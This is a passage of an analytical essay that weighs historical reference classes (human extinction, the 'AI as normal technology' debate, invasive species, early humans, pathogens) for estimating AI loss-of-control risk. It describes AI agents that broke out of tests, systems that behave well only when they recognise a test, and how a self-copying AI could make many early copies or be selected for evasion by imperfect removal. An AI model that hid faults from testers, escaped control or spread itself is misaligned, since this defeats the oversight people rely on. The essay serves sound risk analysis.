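The absence of human extinctions from the record is also a poor guide to the risk, because an extinction would leave nobody to record it. Anyone who checks will find none, whatever the risk was. This is an observation selection effect, in which the process that produces observers also filters what they can observe.

Suppose there have been ten major inventions, and each carried the same chance of causing human extinction, either 1% or 30%. Humanity would survive all ten about 90% of the time if the risk were 1% and 3% of the time if it were 30%, but survivors would see the same clean record in both cases.

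Philosophers disagree about what the survivors should conclude. Some think their survival is evidence that favors the lower risk by about 32 to 1. Others think the survivors should ask only how likely the record is given that somebody is there to read it. That probability is 100% under either risk, so the record doesn't help distinguish between the two risks. The formulas above assume the first view. On the second view, the estimate stays at the prior, however many inventions there have been.

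Some estimates of risk can be checked for survivorship bias. In "An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction", Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) concluded from humanity's 200,000 years of survival that the yearly risk of extinction from natural causes is almost certainly below one in 14,000. They argued that survivorship bias probably doesn't affect this estimate much, partly because the extinction rates of other mammals are consistent with it. Estimates of the risk from technology can't be checked in a similar way, because no other mammals have built technology that could wipe them out.

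The selection effect is much weaker for mass death and loss of control, because people would normally survive to record them. The record does show that no past technology has taken lasting control of important institutions away from people. But nearly all past tools had no goals and couldn't have taken control, so their record is weak evidence about a system that can plan.

### AI as a normal technology

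Narayanan and Kapoor think there is no useful reference class for putting a number on AI risk. They still rely on the history of technology throughout their essay, but they use it to show how societies handle new technologies rather than to calculate a rate. They call AI a "normal" technology, a term they also apply to electricity and the internet, so it doesn't mean trivial. They claim that AI is a tool that people can keep control of without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs.

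Each of the argument's three main parts supports part of the process that made aircraft safer. Slow diffusion leaves time to investigate and correct failures. Control limits what any one system can do when it goes wrong, and resilience helps society survive the failures that still happen.

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish diffusion, the spread of a technology through the economy, from inventing methods and building products. Electric generators were in use for nearly 40 years before they raised productivity much, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades to spread too, with safety concerns slowing it most where errors could do serious harm.

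They reject the choice between trusting an AI system completely and having a person approve every action. They would borrow methods from other fields: audits, monitoring, automatic shutdown when a system crosses a safety threshold, and giving each system access only to what its task requires. They put less weight on alignment, which here means training a model to do what its developers and users intend. A model asked to write a persuasive email can't determine whether the email is for marketing or fraud, so they want the main defences to be outside the model, such as email filters and the screening of orders for dangerous biological materials.

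The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects AI to advance very quickly, disputed six of the essay's claims in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025).

The first disagreement is about how quickly AI spreads. Narayanan and Kapoor pointed to uses such as predicting sepsis in hospitals, where institutions adopt new methods slowly. The AI Futures Project replied that such examples cover only the most cautious adopters. A hospital may take years to approve a sepsis tool while its doctors consult ChatGPT on their own. The group cited a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which AI use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year.

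Narayanan and Kapoor replied in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that access to a technology, or trying it, is not the same as diffusion. They cited an American Medical Association survey in which about 12% of doctors used a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% the year before. The 76% and 12% figures can't both describe the same practice in the same group of doctors, so using either figure requires knowing the exact survey question behind it.

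Broader usage figures partly support both sides. AI reached many people quickly, as the AI Futures Project said, but most of them didn't use it much. The original essay cites a study in which 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, within two years of the first mass-market product. Personal computers had reached only 20% within three years. But most people used AI so rarely that it accounted for between 0.5% and 3.5% of work hours. The guide adds that almost a year after OpenAI released ChatGPT's "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day. Lambert (2026), in *When will average people feel AI's impact?*, wrote that AI was still a negligible part of everyday life.

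These averages don't settle the argument, because the AI Futures Project's forecast depends mainly on adoption by AI companies, governments and militaries. If AI greatly speeds up research inside a few companies, the average office worker's use of it matters little to that forecast. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) told a conference of AI researchers that their own field was the first to face the question of how to adapt.

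The second dispute is over what limits the speed of AI progress. Narayanan and Kapoor note that self-driving cars took over two decades to develop because developers couldn't safely let them learn by crashing. The AI Futures Project points out that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so the delay may reflect how inefficiently today's systems learn from data, and that efficiency could improve. This reply is fair for driving but less convincing for drug trials, where even a brilliant researcher has to wait to see what happens to the patients.

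They also disagree about whether AI can greatly exceed human ability. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting world events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests, because people using simple tools are already close to the limit. The AI Futures Project saw no reason for the limit to be at the human level. It pointed out that the best forecasts kept improving, first when Philip Tetlock identified a small group of unusually accurate "superforecasters" and later when the forecasting site Metaculus found better ways to combine many people's predictions. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that they had never meant the limit was fixed, and that AI can also improve the abilities of people who use it, so people and AI may both get better.

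The fourth dispute, over control, matters most for choosing a reference class. The AI Futures Project agrees that control is valuable while systems are near human level. For more capable systems, it borrows a joke from the computer scientist James Mickens, who divides security threats into Mossad (the Israeli intelligence agency) and everyone else. A good password is enough against everyone else but useless against Mossad. Intelligence agencies facing such opponents also check whether their own staff are loyal, which corresponds to alignment in the analogy. So the AI Futures Project in effect treats advanced AI as a rival agent, while Narayanan and Kapoor treat it as a tool, and each side's safety measures make sense for the class it has chosen.

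The fifth dispute is about speculative risks, which Narayanan and Kapoor define as risks that further research might show to be zero. They count catastrophic misalignment as speculative, but not nuclear war. The AI Futures Project replied that forecasts of nuclear war are also very uncertain. On Metaculus, the middle half of estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 ran from 16% to 40%, and two groups of skilled forecasters differed tenfold on the yearly risk of dying in one. It also noted that some people dismissed the new coronavirus in early March 2020 because most pandemics that people fear never happen. These examples don't make any particular estimate of AI risk reliable, but they do show that lacking a good base rate is no reason to treat a risk as zero.

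Narayanan and Kapoor don't try to look beyond the world they describe. They say doing so would be like trying to predict computers at the start of the Industrial Revolution. The AI Futures Project objected to leaving distant risks for later, because people often regret not having acted decades earlier, for example on antibiotic resistance. The two sides still want many of the same policies, including incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers.

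### What Narayanan and Kapoor have revised

In September 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in their guide that controlling AI without alignment didn't seem particularly hard. A year later, after AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic had broken out of tests, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) were less confident. They wrote in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* that control was not a solved problem and would keep up with more capable agents only if companies invested enough in it. They admitted that they had paid too little attention to risks during development and testing, had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and had underestimated how quickly AI would improve at hacking.

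The admission about development and testing matters most for the comparison with aircraft. The original argument was that risks arise when people deploy AI, so slow diffusion gives society time to respond. Slow diffusion offers much less protection if a system can do harm while its developers are still testing it.

They also think much of the framework held up. Existing control methods would have prevented the best-known incident, and the agents' misbehavior became public while they were still far from causing serious harm. This fits their "continuity hypothesis", which is close to the idea that small failures come before large ones. Narayanan had said in July that the framework holds unless there is a discontinuity, such as AI that improves itself. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) called resilience the most neglected part of managing AI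 risk and wanted to make it central.

### If the technology anticipated its testers

Narayanan and Kapoor's case against catastrophic misalignment relies on testing. They argue that an organization will not give a system important decisions until it has done well at less important ones, and that a system that takes commands too literally "would fail these earlier tests." This is probably true if the system behaves the same way whether or not anyone is testing it.

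From 2009 to 2015, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that recognized an official emissions test and switched the pollution controls fully on. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University discovered the excess by measuring emissions during ordinary driving. The engineers had anticipated the tests and the cars only followed a rule, but regulators learned as little from their laboratory tests as they would have if the cars had planned the evasion themselves.

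Learning from accidents starts with noticing a fault while the failures it causes are still small. An AI system that anticipated its testers would prevent this by hiding its faults, so investigators would have nothing to investigate and designers would have no reason to change anything. Testing the system again after a repair would not show whether the repair had worked, since a system that passed might have been fixed or might have learned to recognize the test. People could still investigate after a large failure if they survived it and could still act on what they found.

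The statistics are also unreliable for a system that behaves differently in tests than in use. If an ordinary machine passes 1,000 independent tests, the formula for a clean record puts its failure rate below about 0.5%. But a system that behaves well whenever it recognizes a test will pass all 1,000 if it recognizes them all, however badly it would behave in use. As with human extinction, the record would look the same whether the risk was high or low.

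Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge this and call deception an important engineering problem. Developers can examine a model's internal workings, use other AI systems to monitor it, and limit the damage with defences outside the model. They can also observe the system in conditions it doesn't recognize as a test, as the West Virginia researchers did. These methods all work best on a system that isn't very good at hiding. Kapoor and Narayanan are somewhat reassured that the agents of 2026 were incompetent at hiding what they had done, but agents that hid it well would have been harder to catch.

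## What do invasive and displacing species predict for AI?

Species spread on their own, whereas tools mostly stay where people put them, and a manufacturer can recall a bad one. A few rats that swim ashore from a wreck can breed, spread across an island and wipe out several kinds of bird, without planning any of it. Ecologists have counted how often newcomers do this kind of damage, but the rate depends on whether one counts the newcomers or the species already living there.

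### The stages of an invasion

*Summary for policymakers of the thematic assessment of invasive alien species* (Roy, Pauchard and colleagues, 2023), written for the intergovernmental biodiversity body IPBES, divides an invasion into transport, introduction, establishment and spread. People transport a species out of its natural range, perhaps in a ship's ballast water, and it is introduced when it reaches a new region. It is established once it sustains a population there without further arrivals, and it spreads if that population expands into new areas. Roy and colleagues call a species invasive only if there is also evidence that it harms native species or ecosystems, so harm is in effect a fifth stage.

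More than 37,000 species have become established in places where people introduced them. Researchers have documented harm from about 3,500 of these, a little under one in ten. The share is 6% for plants, 14% for vertebrates and 22% for invertebrates. These shares are probably underestimates, partly because some species begin to spread only long after they arrive.

Today's commercial AI has passed the introduction stage but arguably not the establishment stage. It is used worldwide, but it still depends on people to run its hardware, like an orchid in a heated Norwegian greenhouse. AI could establish itself by copying itself onto computers that nobody had given it, which is closer to how a pathogen spreads. People might also maintain it indefinitely because it is useful, as they do with wheat. The chance of eventual harm rises with each stage passed, so a forecaster has to decide which stage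 AI has reached before using any of the rates below.

### The tens rule

In 1996 the ecologists Mark Williamson and Alastair Fitter proposed the "tens rule". About one in ten imported species gets into the wild, about one in ten of those establishes itself, and about one in ten of the established species becomes a pest. Under this rule, about 1 in 1,000 imported species becomes a pest. By "one in ten" they meant anything from 5% to 20%, so the overall rate could be anywhere from 1 in 8,000 to 1 in 125.

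Jeschke and Strayer (2005), in *Invasion success of vertebrates in Europe and North America*, tested the tens rule on all the freshwater fish, mammals and birds native to either continent. About 50% of the species that people introduced to the other continent established themselves, and about 50% of those spread. If half of species succeeded at each of the rule's three stages, 1 in 8 would pass all three, which is 125 times the rule's 1 in 1,000.

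But 1 in 8 is only an illustration. Jeschke and Strayer found rates near 50% for establishment and spread, but people had introduced only about 5% of the native vertebrates to the other continent. Out of 1,000 native species, then, about 50 crossed the Atlantic, 25 established themselves and 12 or 13 spread. That is 1 in 80 native species, or 1 in 4 introduced species. The second rate fits AI better, because people have already introduced it. The rate of known harm is lower than the rate of spread. If half of introduced vertebrates establish themselves and 14% of those are known to be harmful, about 7% of introductions lead to known harm.

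Other studies also found rates well above one in ten. *Across islands and continents, mammals are more successful invaders than birds* (Jeschke, 2008) found that 79% of introduced mammals established themselves and 63% of those became invasive, so about half of all introduced mammals became invasive. For birds the figures were 50% and 34%, or about one in six overall. *Quantifying vulnerability to plant invasion across global ecosystems* (Pfadenhauer and Bradley, 2024) measured only the share of established plants that became harmful. That share averaged 17% at the scale of countries and 25% at the scale of continents, and ranged from 7% to 34% among well-sampled environments. The original rule had relied on small groups of plants in Britain and Australia.

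Some of the high rates could be overestimates, because failed introductions often leave no record. Suppose people release 100 species and ten establish themselves, but naturalists notice only 20 of the releases, including the ten that succeeded. The recorded success rate would be 50%, when the true rate was 10%. This is less of a problem for mammals and birds that people released on purpose and wrote about than for insects that arrived in timber.

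A species' average success rate also hides a lot of variation between places. The sea walnut, a kind of comb jelly, contributed to the collapse of anchovy stocks in the Black Sea by eating the plankton that anchovies fed on. It also reached the Mediterranean, the Baltic and the North Sea, where nothing similar happened. *Support for major hypotheses in invasion biology is uneven and declining* (Jeschke, Gómez Aparicio and colleagues, 2012) reviewed the evidence for six well-known hypotheses. The tens rule was among the less well supported. Hypotheses about how an invader interacts with its new surroundings had more support, such as the idea that invaders thrive because they have left their natural enemies behind.

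*Determinants of vertebrate invasion success in Europe and North America* (Jeschke and Strayer, 2006) identifies how often people introduce a species as the one strong general predictor of its success. A species that fails nine times out of ten still has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 independent attempts. Companies release new AI systems constantly and run many copies of each, which is a reason to expect AI to be at the high end of these rates. However, systems from the same developer tend to fail in the same ways, so 20 releases are less likely to include a success than 20 independent attempts.

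### Why predators cause more extinctions than competitors

Roy and colleagues report that invasive species contributed to 60% of recorded global extinctions of animals and plants, and were the only known cause of 16%. These figures are shares of extinctions, so they don't measure the chance that an invader causes one. That chance could be much lower, just as very few people who go outdoors are struck by lightning even though most people who are struck were outdoors.

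Local extinctions, in which a species disappears from one area but may survive elsewhere, give a better estimate. At least 218 invasive species have caused 1,215 of them. Those 218 are about 6% of the alien species known to be harmful and 0.6% of all established alien species. So a small number of alien species do a great deal of damage, while most have no recorded role in eliminating another species.

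Many of the worst invasive species are predators on islands. *Open border ecosystems* cites a count by Doherty and colleagues that found invasive predators contributed to the extinction of 87 bird, 45 mammal and 10 reptile species, or 58% of all recent extinctions in those groups. On Guam, for example, the brown tree snake eliminated the Guam flycatcher and many other bird populations. About 90% of the global extinctions in which invaders were a major cause happened on islands.

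*Avian extinction and mammalian introductions on oceanic islands* (Blackburn, Cassey and colleagues, 2004) compared 220 islands. A bird species was more likely to have disappeared from an island if more species of predatory mammal had become established there after European colonization, and the effect was larger for birds found nowhere else. Freitas-Groff estimates from these results that each additional predator species raises a bird species' chance of disappearing from an island by roughly 0.6 percentage points. At that rate, four introduced predator species would eliminate about one bird species on average from an island with 50.

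The study only shows a correlation, and islands with more predators may also have had more settlers clearing forest. But settlers brought goats and rabbits as well as cats, so if forest clearance were the real cause, introduced herbivores should have predicted extinctions too. Freitas-Groff takes the effect of herbivores in that study to be zero.

Blackburn and colleagues also found that islands with more predators don't have a larger share of threatened birds today. They suggest that the vulnerable species there have already died out. Anyone who studied only the surviving birds might conclude that predators were harmless. The same selection effect makes humanity's own survival hard to interpret.

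Invasive species harm native species more often by competing with them than by preying on them. In the IPBES assessment, competition accounts for 24% of the documented ways invaders cause this harm, and predation for 18%. But competitors are much less likely to drive a native species extinct, because competition usually eases as the losing species becomes rare.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that an island can feed 1,000 birds and a newcomer arrives that eats 60% of their food. The bird population falls to about 400 and stays there, because the remaining food can feed that many. Now suppose rats arrive instead. They live mainly on seeds and insects but also eat enough eggs that the bird population falls by 10% a year. Nothing stops this decline, because the rats have plenty of other food when birds become scarce. After 66 years, less than one bird is left. If the rats ate only birds, they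 would go hungry before the birds died out, and the birds might recover.

Island birds are also unusually easy to kill. Many evolved without ground mammals, so they nest on the ground, fly badly or not at all, and show little fear. Their populations are small to begin with and have nowhere else to go.

Grey squirrels are a good example of how competition between species tends to end. Victorians brought them to Britain from North America, and they have since replaced red squirrels in most of England by taking their food and carrying a virus that kills red squirrels. Red squirrels survive in much of Scotland and across continental Europe. Freitas-Groff mentions an old ecological principle that two species with the same needs cannot coexist, but notes it doesn't seem to have much empirical support.

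There are exceptions. Dingoes arrived in Australia at least 3,500 years ago, and competition from them may have helped eliminate the thylacine, a striped marsupial predator, from the mainland. Black rats are the only documented cause of the extinction of two species of Galápagos rice rat, which they may have outcompeted or infected. A competitor that takes all of a resource or makes a place uninhabitable can be as deadly as a predator.

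If AI resembles a competitor, its most likely effect is to leave people alive with a smaller share of the world's resources. This would be loss of control if the remaining share were small enough and people couldn't get the rest back. To be like the rats on the island, AI would have to keep killing people when few were left and need nothing from them. A system might keep killing if it treated survivors as a threat, or if its activities made the planet uninhabitable.

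People resemble island birds in that they have never faced an opponent more intelligent than themselves. In numbers and range, they are more like a mainland species, with more than eight billion people spread across every continent, in climates from the Arctic to the Sahara. The size of the population protects mainly against threats that are local or slow, because people could not escape a danger that followed them everywhere.

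### The second species argument

Many people who worry about AI compare it with one particular newcomer, *Homo sapiens*. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) observes that gorillas are stronger than people, yet their fate now depends more on people than on gorillas. He expects humanity's fate to depend in the same way on machines if they become much more intelligent than we are. Ngo (2020), in *AGI safety from first principles*, named this the "second species" argument, because humanity might become only the second most powerful species on Earth. "AGI" is artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most of what people can. The argument goes roughly as follows:

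1. Humans control the world more than any other species does because their intelligence lets them coordinate complex societies and use advanced technology.
2. People will build AI systems that are much more intelligent than humans.
3. Those systems will be autonomous agents that pursue large-scale goals.
4. Their goals will conflict with ours.
5. Therefore the AI systems will gain control of humanity's future.

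Ngo claims only that there is a significant chance of this without a concerted effort to prevent it. The history of species supports the first premise but has little bearing on the third and fourth, which are about how people train AI. In the report's final part, Ngo defends the third by arguing that many training environments reward goal-directed behavior and that some goals will grow in scope. Ngo defends the fourth by arguing that human desires are complicated and our tools for shaping an AI's goals are inadequate.

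The conclusion is about loss of control, not extinction. Gorillas are endangered but still alive. AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk* also concludes that the future will lose most of its value, which requires an extra premise about what the AI systems would do with their control.

Carlsmith objects that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice. AI Impacts makes the same point with elephants and moths. If greater intelligence reliably led to control, there should be many pairs of species in which the more intelligent one dominates, but there seem to be hardly any that don't include humans. Freitas-Groff accounts for this objection in some of his estimates by dividing the number of extinctions that humans caused by the number of primate species.

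A defender of the argument can reply that control requires crossing a threshold, which only humans have done. Chimpanzees can't set traps across a continent or write down where mice nest. Bostrom suggested in 2015 that chimpanzees haven't switched humanity off because we anticipate threats and plan around them, and said a superintelligent system would do this much better than we do. This reply is plausible, but it leaves humans as the only clear example supporting the first premise.

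Culture may also explain more of human dominance than individual intelligence does. Carlsmith notes that a single human without tools or education would probably do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments. People became dominant by building up knowledge over generations and working in large groups. If so, a very clever AI system on its own might have little power. That would not make AI safe, because developers train AI systems on a large part of what people have written, and the systems can also work in groups and make technology. But people could use their accumulated knowledge to respond to AI, whereas gorillas had no comparable knowledge to use in responding to humans.

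In a 2024 essay, Carlsmith reduced the argument to one premise and a conclusion. The premise is that AGIs would be like a second advanced species on Earth, more powerful than humans, and the conclusion is "That's scary." He called this very far from airtight, but liked it as a way to explain the worry in two sentences.

### What happened when humans arrived

The arrival of humans is the worst case in the organism class. Freitas-Groff, using a 2008 study by the paleontologist Anthony Barnosky, estimates that half of all megafauna species (mammals heavier than about 44 kilograms) and two-thirds of their genera (groups of related species) went extinct. A different source, which includes medium-sized mammals, gives 34%. The extinctions took place over tens of thousands of years and included mammoths, giant ground sloths and the rhinoceros-sized marsupial *Diprotodon*.

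Researchers have argued for decades about how much people and climate each contributed to the extinctions of large animals. The evidence against people as the main cause is strongest in North America, where they spread at about the time the last ice age was ending. But large animals had survived many earlier climate swings, and the extinctions came at different times on different continents, broadly following human arrival. The clearest case is New Zealand, where Polynesians settled in about the thirteenth century, when the climate was fairly stable. All nine species of moa, large flightless birds, were gone within about two hundred years.

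People caused these extinctions without needing to kill most of the animals each year. Large mammals breed slowly, and an elephant has a calf only every four or five years, so hunting that kills a few per cent more adults each year than births replace will eventually eliminate the population. Smaller mammals breed faster, and far fewer of their species disappeared. Africa also lost a smaller share of its large animals than Australia or the Americas, possibly because those animals had evolved alongside human hunters and learned to avoid them.

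The share of species lost therefore depends heavily on which residents are counted. It is about half for large mammals. For all mammals, Freitas-Groff projects that 16% of species will be extinct within a century, based on how threatened they are now, but only between 1% and 2% have gone extinct since 1500. Humans are heavy and slow to breed, so they resemble the mammals that did worst, but they are also far more numerous than any mammoth population was and can organise a defence.

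Other human species may be a closer comparison than mammoths. Neanderthals hunted many of the same animals as *Homo sapiens*, and AI systems built to do human work may come to need many of the same resources as people, such as land and energy. Neanderthals disappeared about 40,000 years ago, thousands of years after *Homo sapiens* began spreading through Europe. The two groups interbred, and most people whose ancestors lived outside Africa carry 1–2% Neanderthal DNA. Some researchers think *Homo sapiens* outcompeted the Neanderthals, while others think the smaller Neanderthal population was partly absorbed into the larger *Homo sapiens* one. Raia and colleagues (2020) modelled the climates in which several human species lived and concluded that Neanderthals, *Homo erectus* and *Homo heidelbergensis* had each lost much of their suitable climate shortly before they died out. They said competition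 with *Homo sapiens* may have made things worse for the Neanderthals.

The extinction of other human species doesn't give us a clear base rate. Most of the around 18 species in the genus *Homo* had died out before *Homo sapiens* could have met them, so they shouldn't count as trials. Every other species that was still alive when our ancestors spread out of Africa is now extinct, so the rate among those species could be anywhere from zero to 100%, depending on how much of the blame belongs to *Homo sapiens*. Counting all 18 species would give a rate of about 6% if *Homo sapiens* helped to eliminate only the Neanderthals. Adding *Homo floresiensis*, a very small species from the Indonesian island of Flores, would double that rate, though the evidence that we contributed to its extinction is weak.

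Absorption is also hard to apply to AI, since people can't interbreed with software. AI Impacts quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who thought some kind of merger between people and machines was probably our best-case scenario. It would be odd to count a gradual, voluntary merger as extinction.

After humans arrived, far more species came under human control than went extinct. The aurochs, the wild ancestor of cattle, died out in Poland in 1627. There are now more than a billion cattle, and people decide where nearly all of them live and when they die. House mice spread around the world on ships. A forecaster who counted only extinctions would classify both cattle and mice as survivors, although cattle can fairly be said to have lost control.

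### Which differences raise or lower the estimate?

Freitas-Groff has no strong view but leans slightly towards thinking that the record of species understates the risk from AI. One reason is that an AI system might be far more intelligent in absolute terms than any animal, and might use that intelligence to improve itself. Most of Australia's large animals disappeared after the first people arrived, even though those people had stone tools and much the same brains as people today.

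AI could also act faster. Many of the large mammals took thousands of years to disappear. Freitas-Groff assumes that advanced AI would do more in a given time than humans do, so he converts ten or fifty years of AI activity into a longer period of human activity before applying the historical rates. This raises the estimate for any fixed number of years, but the size of the adjustment depends on uncertain comparisons between computers and brains.

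Foresight, which rats mostly lack, also raises the estimate. Newcomers can also be deadly without attacking anyone. Changes to an ecosystem's soil, water or other features account for 27% of the documented ways invaders harm native species, more than competition or predation. Freitas-Groff mentions a much older case in which cyanobacteria, the first organisms to release oxygen through photosynthesis, may have set off a global freeze. An AI system with advanced technology and no interest in people could change the environment far faster than bacteria can.

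But many of the things that make newcomers deadly may not apply to AI, which doesn't need to eat people and doesn't carry germs. Freitas-Groff replies that predation, disease and over-hunting all involve a species using its surroundings without regard to its neighbors, and that AI might do this too. This reply is fair for resources and loss of control but weaker for extinction. The rats in the example above kill the last birds as a direct result of how they feed, while AI would need some other reason to kill the last people.

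People can also remove a newcomer if they notice it early enough. Over the past century, 88% of attempts to eradicate invasive species on 998 islands succeeded, according to Roy and colleagues. Most attempts in the sea and in connected waterways failed because the species could return from neighbouring waters. AI that runs only in a few large data centres is more like an invasive species on an island, and AI whose weights anyone can download is more like one in the sea. The megafauna rate in particular leaves out eradication, a defence that humans would have against AI but mammoths did not have against people.

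The most important difference is still that people build AI systems and choose which ones to use. This should lower the risk estimate a lot if developers can tell what they have built. But people select for what they can observe, and Carlsmith worries about systems that are attractive to deploy yet would seek power in ways nobody intended.

Deliberate introductions of species show how much depends on testing. Roy and colleagues note that people introduced many invasive species on purpose for their expected benefits, without considering the harm. In 1935 Australian scientists released cane toads to eat the beetles that were damaging sugar cane. The toads did little to control the beetles, spread over much of northern Australia and poisoned the native animals that tried to eat them. Today, before releasing an insect to control a weed, biologists normally test it in quarantine by offering it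 a range of native plants and crops to see what else it eats. This works well partly because being watched doesn't change what an insect eats, whereas an AI system that anticipates its testers can behave differently during a test.

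## What do pathogens and evolving replicators predict for AI?

Pathogens spread faster than rats or cane toads, and some evolve within months in response to whatever people use against them. Epidemiologists can calculate the chance that a handful of cases will grow into an epidemic. The same calculation works for a computer worm or for an AI system that copies itself onto other people's machines.

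### When does an outbreak take off?

The reproduction number, R, is the average number of people that one infected person infects. *A Bayesian modelling framework with model comparison for epidemics with super-spreading* uses the symbol R₀ for the value of R when everybody is susceptible. R falls once some people are immune or start avoiding each other. For AI, R would be the average number of working copies that each copy makes before somebody deletes it, so it would depend on the security of the computers as well as on the AI system.

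If R is below 1, each generation of cases is smaller on average than the one before, and the outbreak is certain to end. At R = 0.9, a single case leads to an outbreak of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 cases on average. If R is above 1, the outbreak can grow exponentially, but it can also end early if the first few people happen to infect nobody.

A simple model gives the chance of this. Suppose infected people transmit the disease at a constant rate and recover at a constant rate. As *Exploration of Superspreading Events in 2015 MERS-CoV Outbreak in Korea* notes, the number of people each of them infects then has a geometric distribution. At R = 2, transmission happens twice as often as recovery, so the next event for any infected person is a recovery with probability 1/3 and a new infection with probability 2/3. Let q be the probability that an outbreak starting from one person dies out. Either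 that person recovers first, or there are soon two infected people and the chains from both have to die out:

q = 1/3 + (2/3)q²

The solutions are q = 1 and q = 1/2. *Risk factors for the evolutionary emergence of pathogens* gives the rule that the smaller solution is correct. For any R above 1, the same steps lead to q = 1/R.

At R = 2, one introduction dies out half the time, but ten independent introductions all die out about once in a thousand times, since (1/2)¹⁰ = 1/1,024. An outbreak that starts with ten cases at once has the same odds. A virus can't arrange to start this way, but an AI system that plans could make many copies at the start, so that bad luck would be unlikely to end its spread.

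Real epidemics spread less evenly than the geometric model assumes. *Estimating the overdispersion in COVID-19 transmission using outbreak sizes outside China* suggests that about 10% of infected people may have caused 80% of the transmission. Epidemiologists describe this unevenness with a parameter k, which is 1 for the geometric model and was about 0.1 for COVID-19. With k = 0.1 and R still at 2, a single introduction dies out about 89% of the time, and ten introductions all die out 31% of the time.

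Copying by AI could be just as uneven, because most computers couldn't run a large model while a data centre could run thousands of copies. In that case, several escapes that failed to spread would be weak evidence that R was below 1.

R may not stay below 1, because each case is a chance for a mutation that raises it above 1, even in a chain of infections that will die out. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that one case in 1,000 produces such a variant. At R = 0.9, each introduction leads to ten cases on average, so 100 introductions would produce about one variant. At R = 0.5, each introduction leads to two cases on average, so one variant would take about 500 introductions.

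### What imperfect removal leaves behind

Suppose defenders find a million unwanted copies of a program and remove 99.99% of them. If the number of remaining copies doubles every day, the 100 that are left will grow to more than a million again in two weeks.

The regrown population may also be harder to remove. Suppose ten of the original million copies had a heritable trait that protected them completely, and the other 90 survivors were lucky. The first removal then raised the trait's share from one copy in 100,000 to one in ten. After 14 doublings there are about 1.6 million copies, including about 160,000 with the trait. The same method now removes about 90% of the population. Nearly all the survivors have the trait, so a third attempt removes only about 0.1% of them.

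This only happens if the copies differ in ways that they pass on. If all 100 survivors escaped only because their computers were switched off that day, the method would work just as well the next time. Copies of an ordinary worm have few differences to pass on, but copies of an AI system could have more, since they might keep separate memories, rewrite their own instructions or receive further training.

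Bacteria, such as the penicillin-resistant *Staphylococcus* in British hospitals, are the best-documented example of selection by imperfect removal. A study in *The Lancet* estimated that resistant bacterial infections directly caused about 1.27 million deaths worldwide in 2019. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* generalizes from such cases, warning that any attempt to control the reproduction of evolving AI will select most strongly for escape unless the control is perfect.

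Testing selects for evasion only under some conditions. In the model in *Diagnostic testing and the evolution of detection avoidance by pathogens*, pathogens evolve to avoid detection only once testing passes a threshold, and if isolation is ineffective enough, no amount of testing selects for avoidance. A pathogen gains little from evading a test if people who test positive carry on as before. With enough testing and isolation, the pathogen goes extinct. The worst case for defenders is intermediate control, which is strong enough to reward evasion but too weak to end the outbreak.

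*How to Use a Chemotherapeutic Agent* describes a widely accepted belief in agriculture that pesticides stay effective longer when farmers use them to contain a pest instead of trying to eradicate it. The surviving susceptible insects compete with the resistant ones and slow their spread. The paper also found situations in which aggressive treatment, the usual approach to cancer, takes longer to fail than containment would, even when it does fail. For AI, containment would mean knowingly leaving some rogue copies running, which would be hard to defend to anyone whose computers they were using.

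### Why smallpox eradication worked

Smallpox is the only human infectious disease ever eradicated. The campaign succeeded without perfect control because an outbreak dies out once each case infects fewer than one other person on average. If each case would otherwise infect R people, this requires blocking more than 1 − 1/R of transmission, or a little over 80% when R is five. In the final years, health workers searched for cases and vaccinated the people around them. They missed some infections, but the remaining chains of transmission died out, and the last natural case was in Somalia in 1977.

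Evolution would have defeated the smallpox eradication campaign only if some variant could keep R, the average number of people each case infects, above 1 among vaccinated people, and none appeared. Smallpox was also unusually easy to find. It caused an obvious rash, had no animal host to return from, and didn't persist in people who had recovered.

A self-copying AI system might have none of these weaknesses. It could run unnoticed on a busy server, and a copy on a disconnected disk could stay intact for years until somebody started it again. Smallpox virus is also still in storage, but only in two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, and that small number makes them manageable.

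### How often are epidemics severe?

Most epidemics are small, but very large ones are less rare than a short record suggests. In *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021) compiled a global dataset covering four centuries. They measured an epidemic's intensity as its deaths divided by the world's population and by its duration. The influenza of 1918–1920 was the most intense in the dataset. The yearly probability of an epidemic that intense has varied from about 0.3% to nearly 2% since 1600, and they estimate today's rate at about one in 400 years.

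*Large pandemics are statistically more likely than we thought*, from Duke-NUS, puts the yearly chance of a pandemic with an impact like COVID-19's at about 2%. If yearly rates stayed constant for 50 years, the chance of at least one pandemic would be about 64% at the COVID-19 scale and 12% at the 1918 scale. The researchers warn that the yearly probability of extreme epidemics could as much as triple in the coming decades as environmental change brings people into contact with more animal diseases.

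In a 2021 conference abstract, Marani and colleagues also extrapolated to a pandemic that would kill most of the world's population. They estimated that one would now occur more than once every 12,000 years on average, or at least a 0.8% chance per century, even if a vaccine or treatment became available within a year. But the 1918 influenza killed only a few per cent of people, so the estimate depends on the fitted curve holding for epidemics far deadlier than any in the data.

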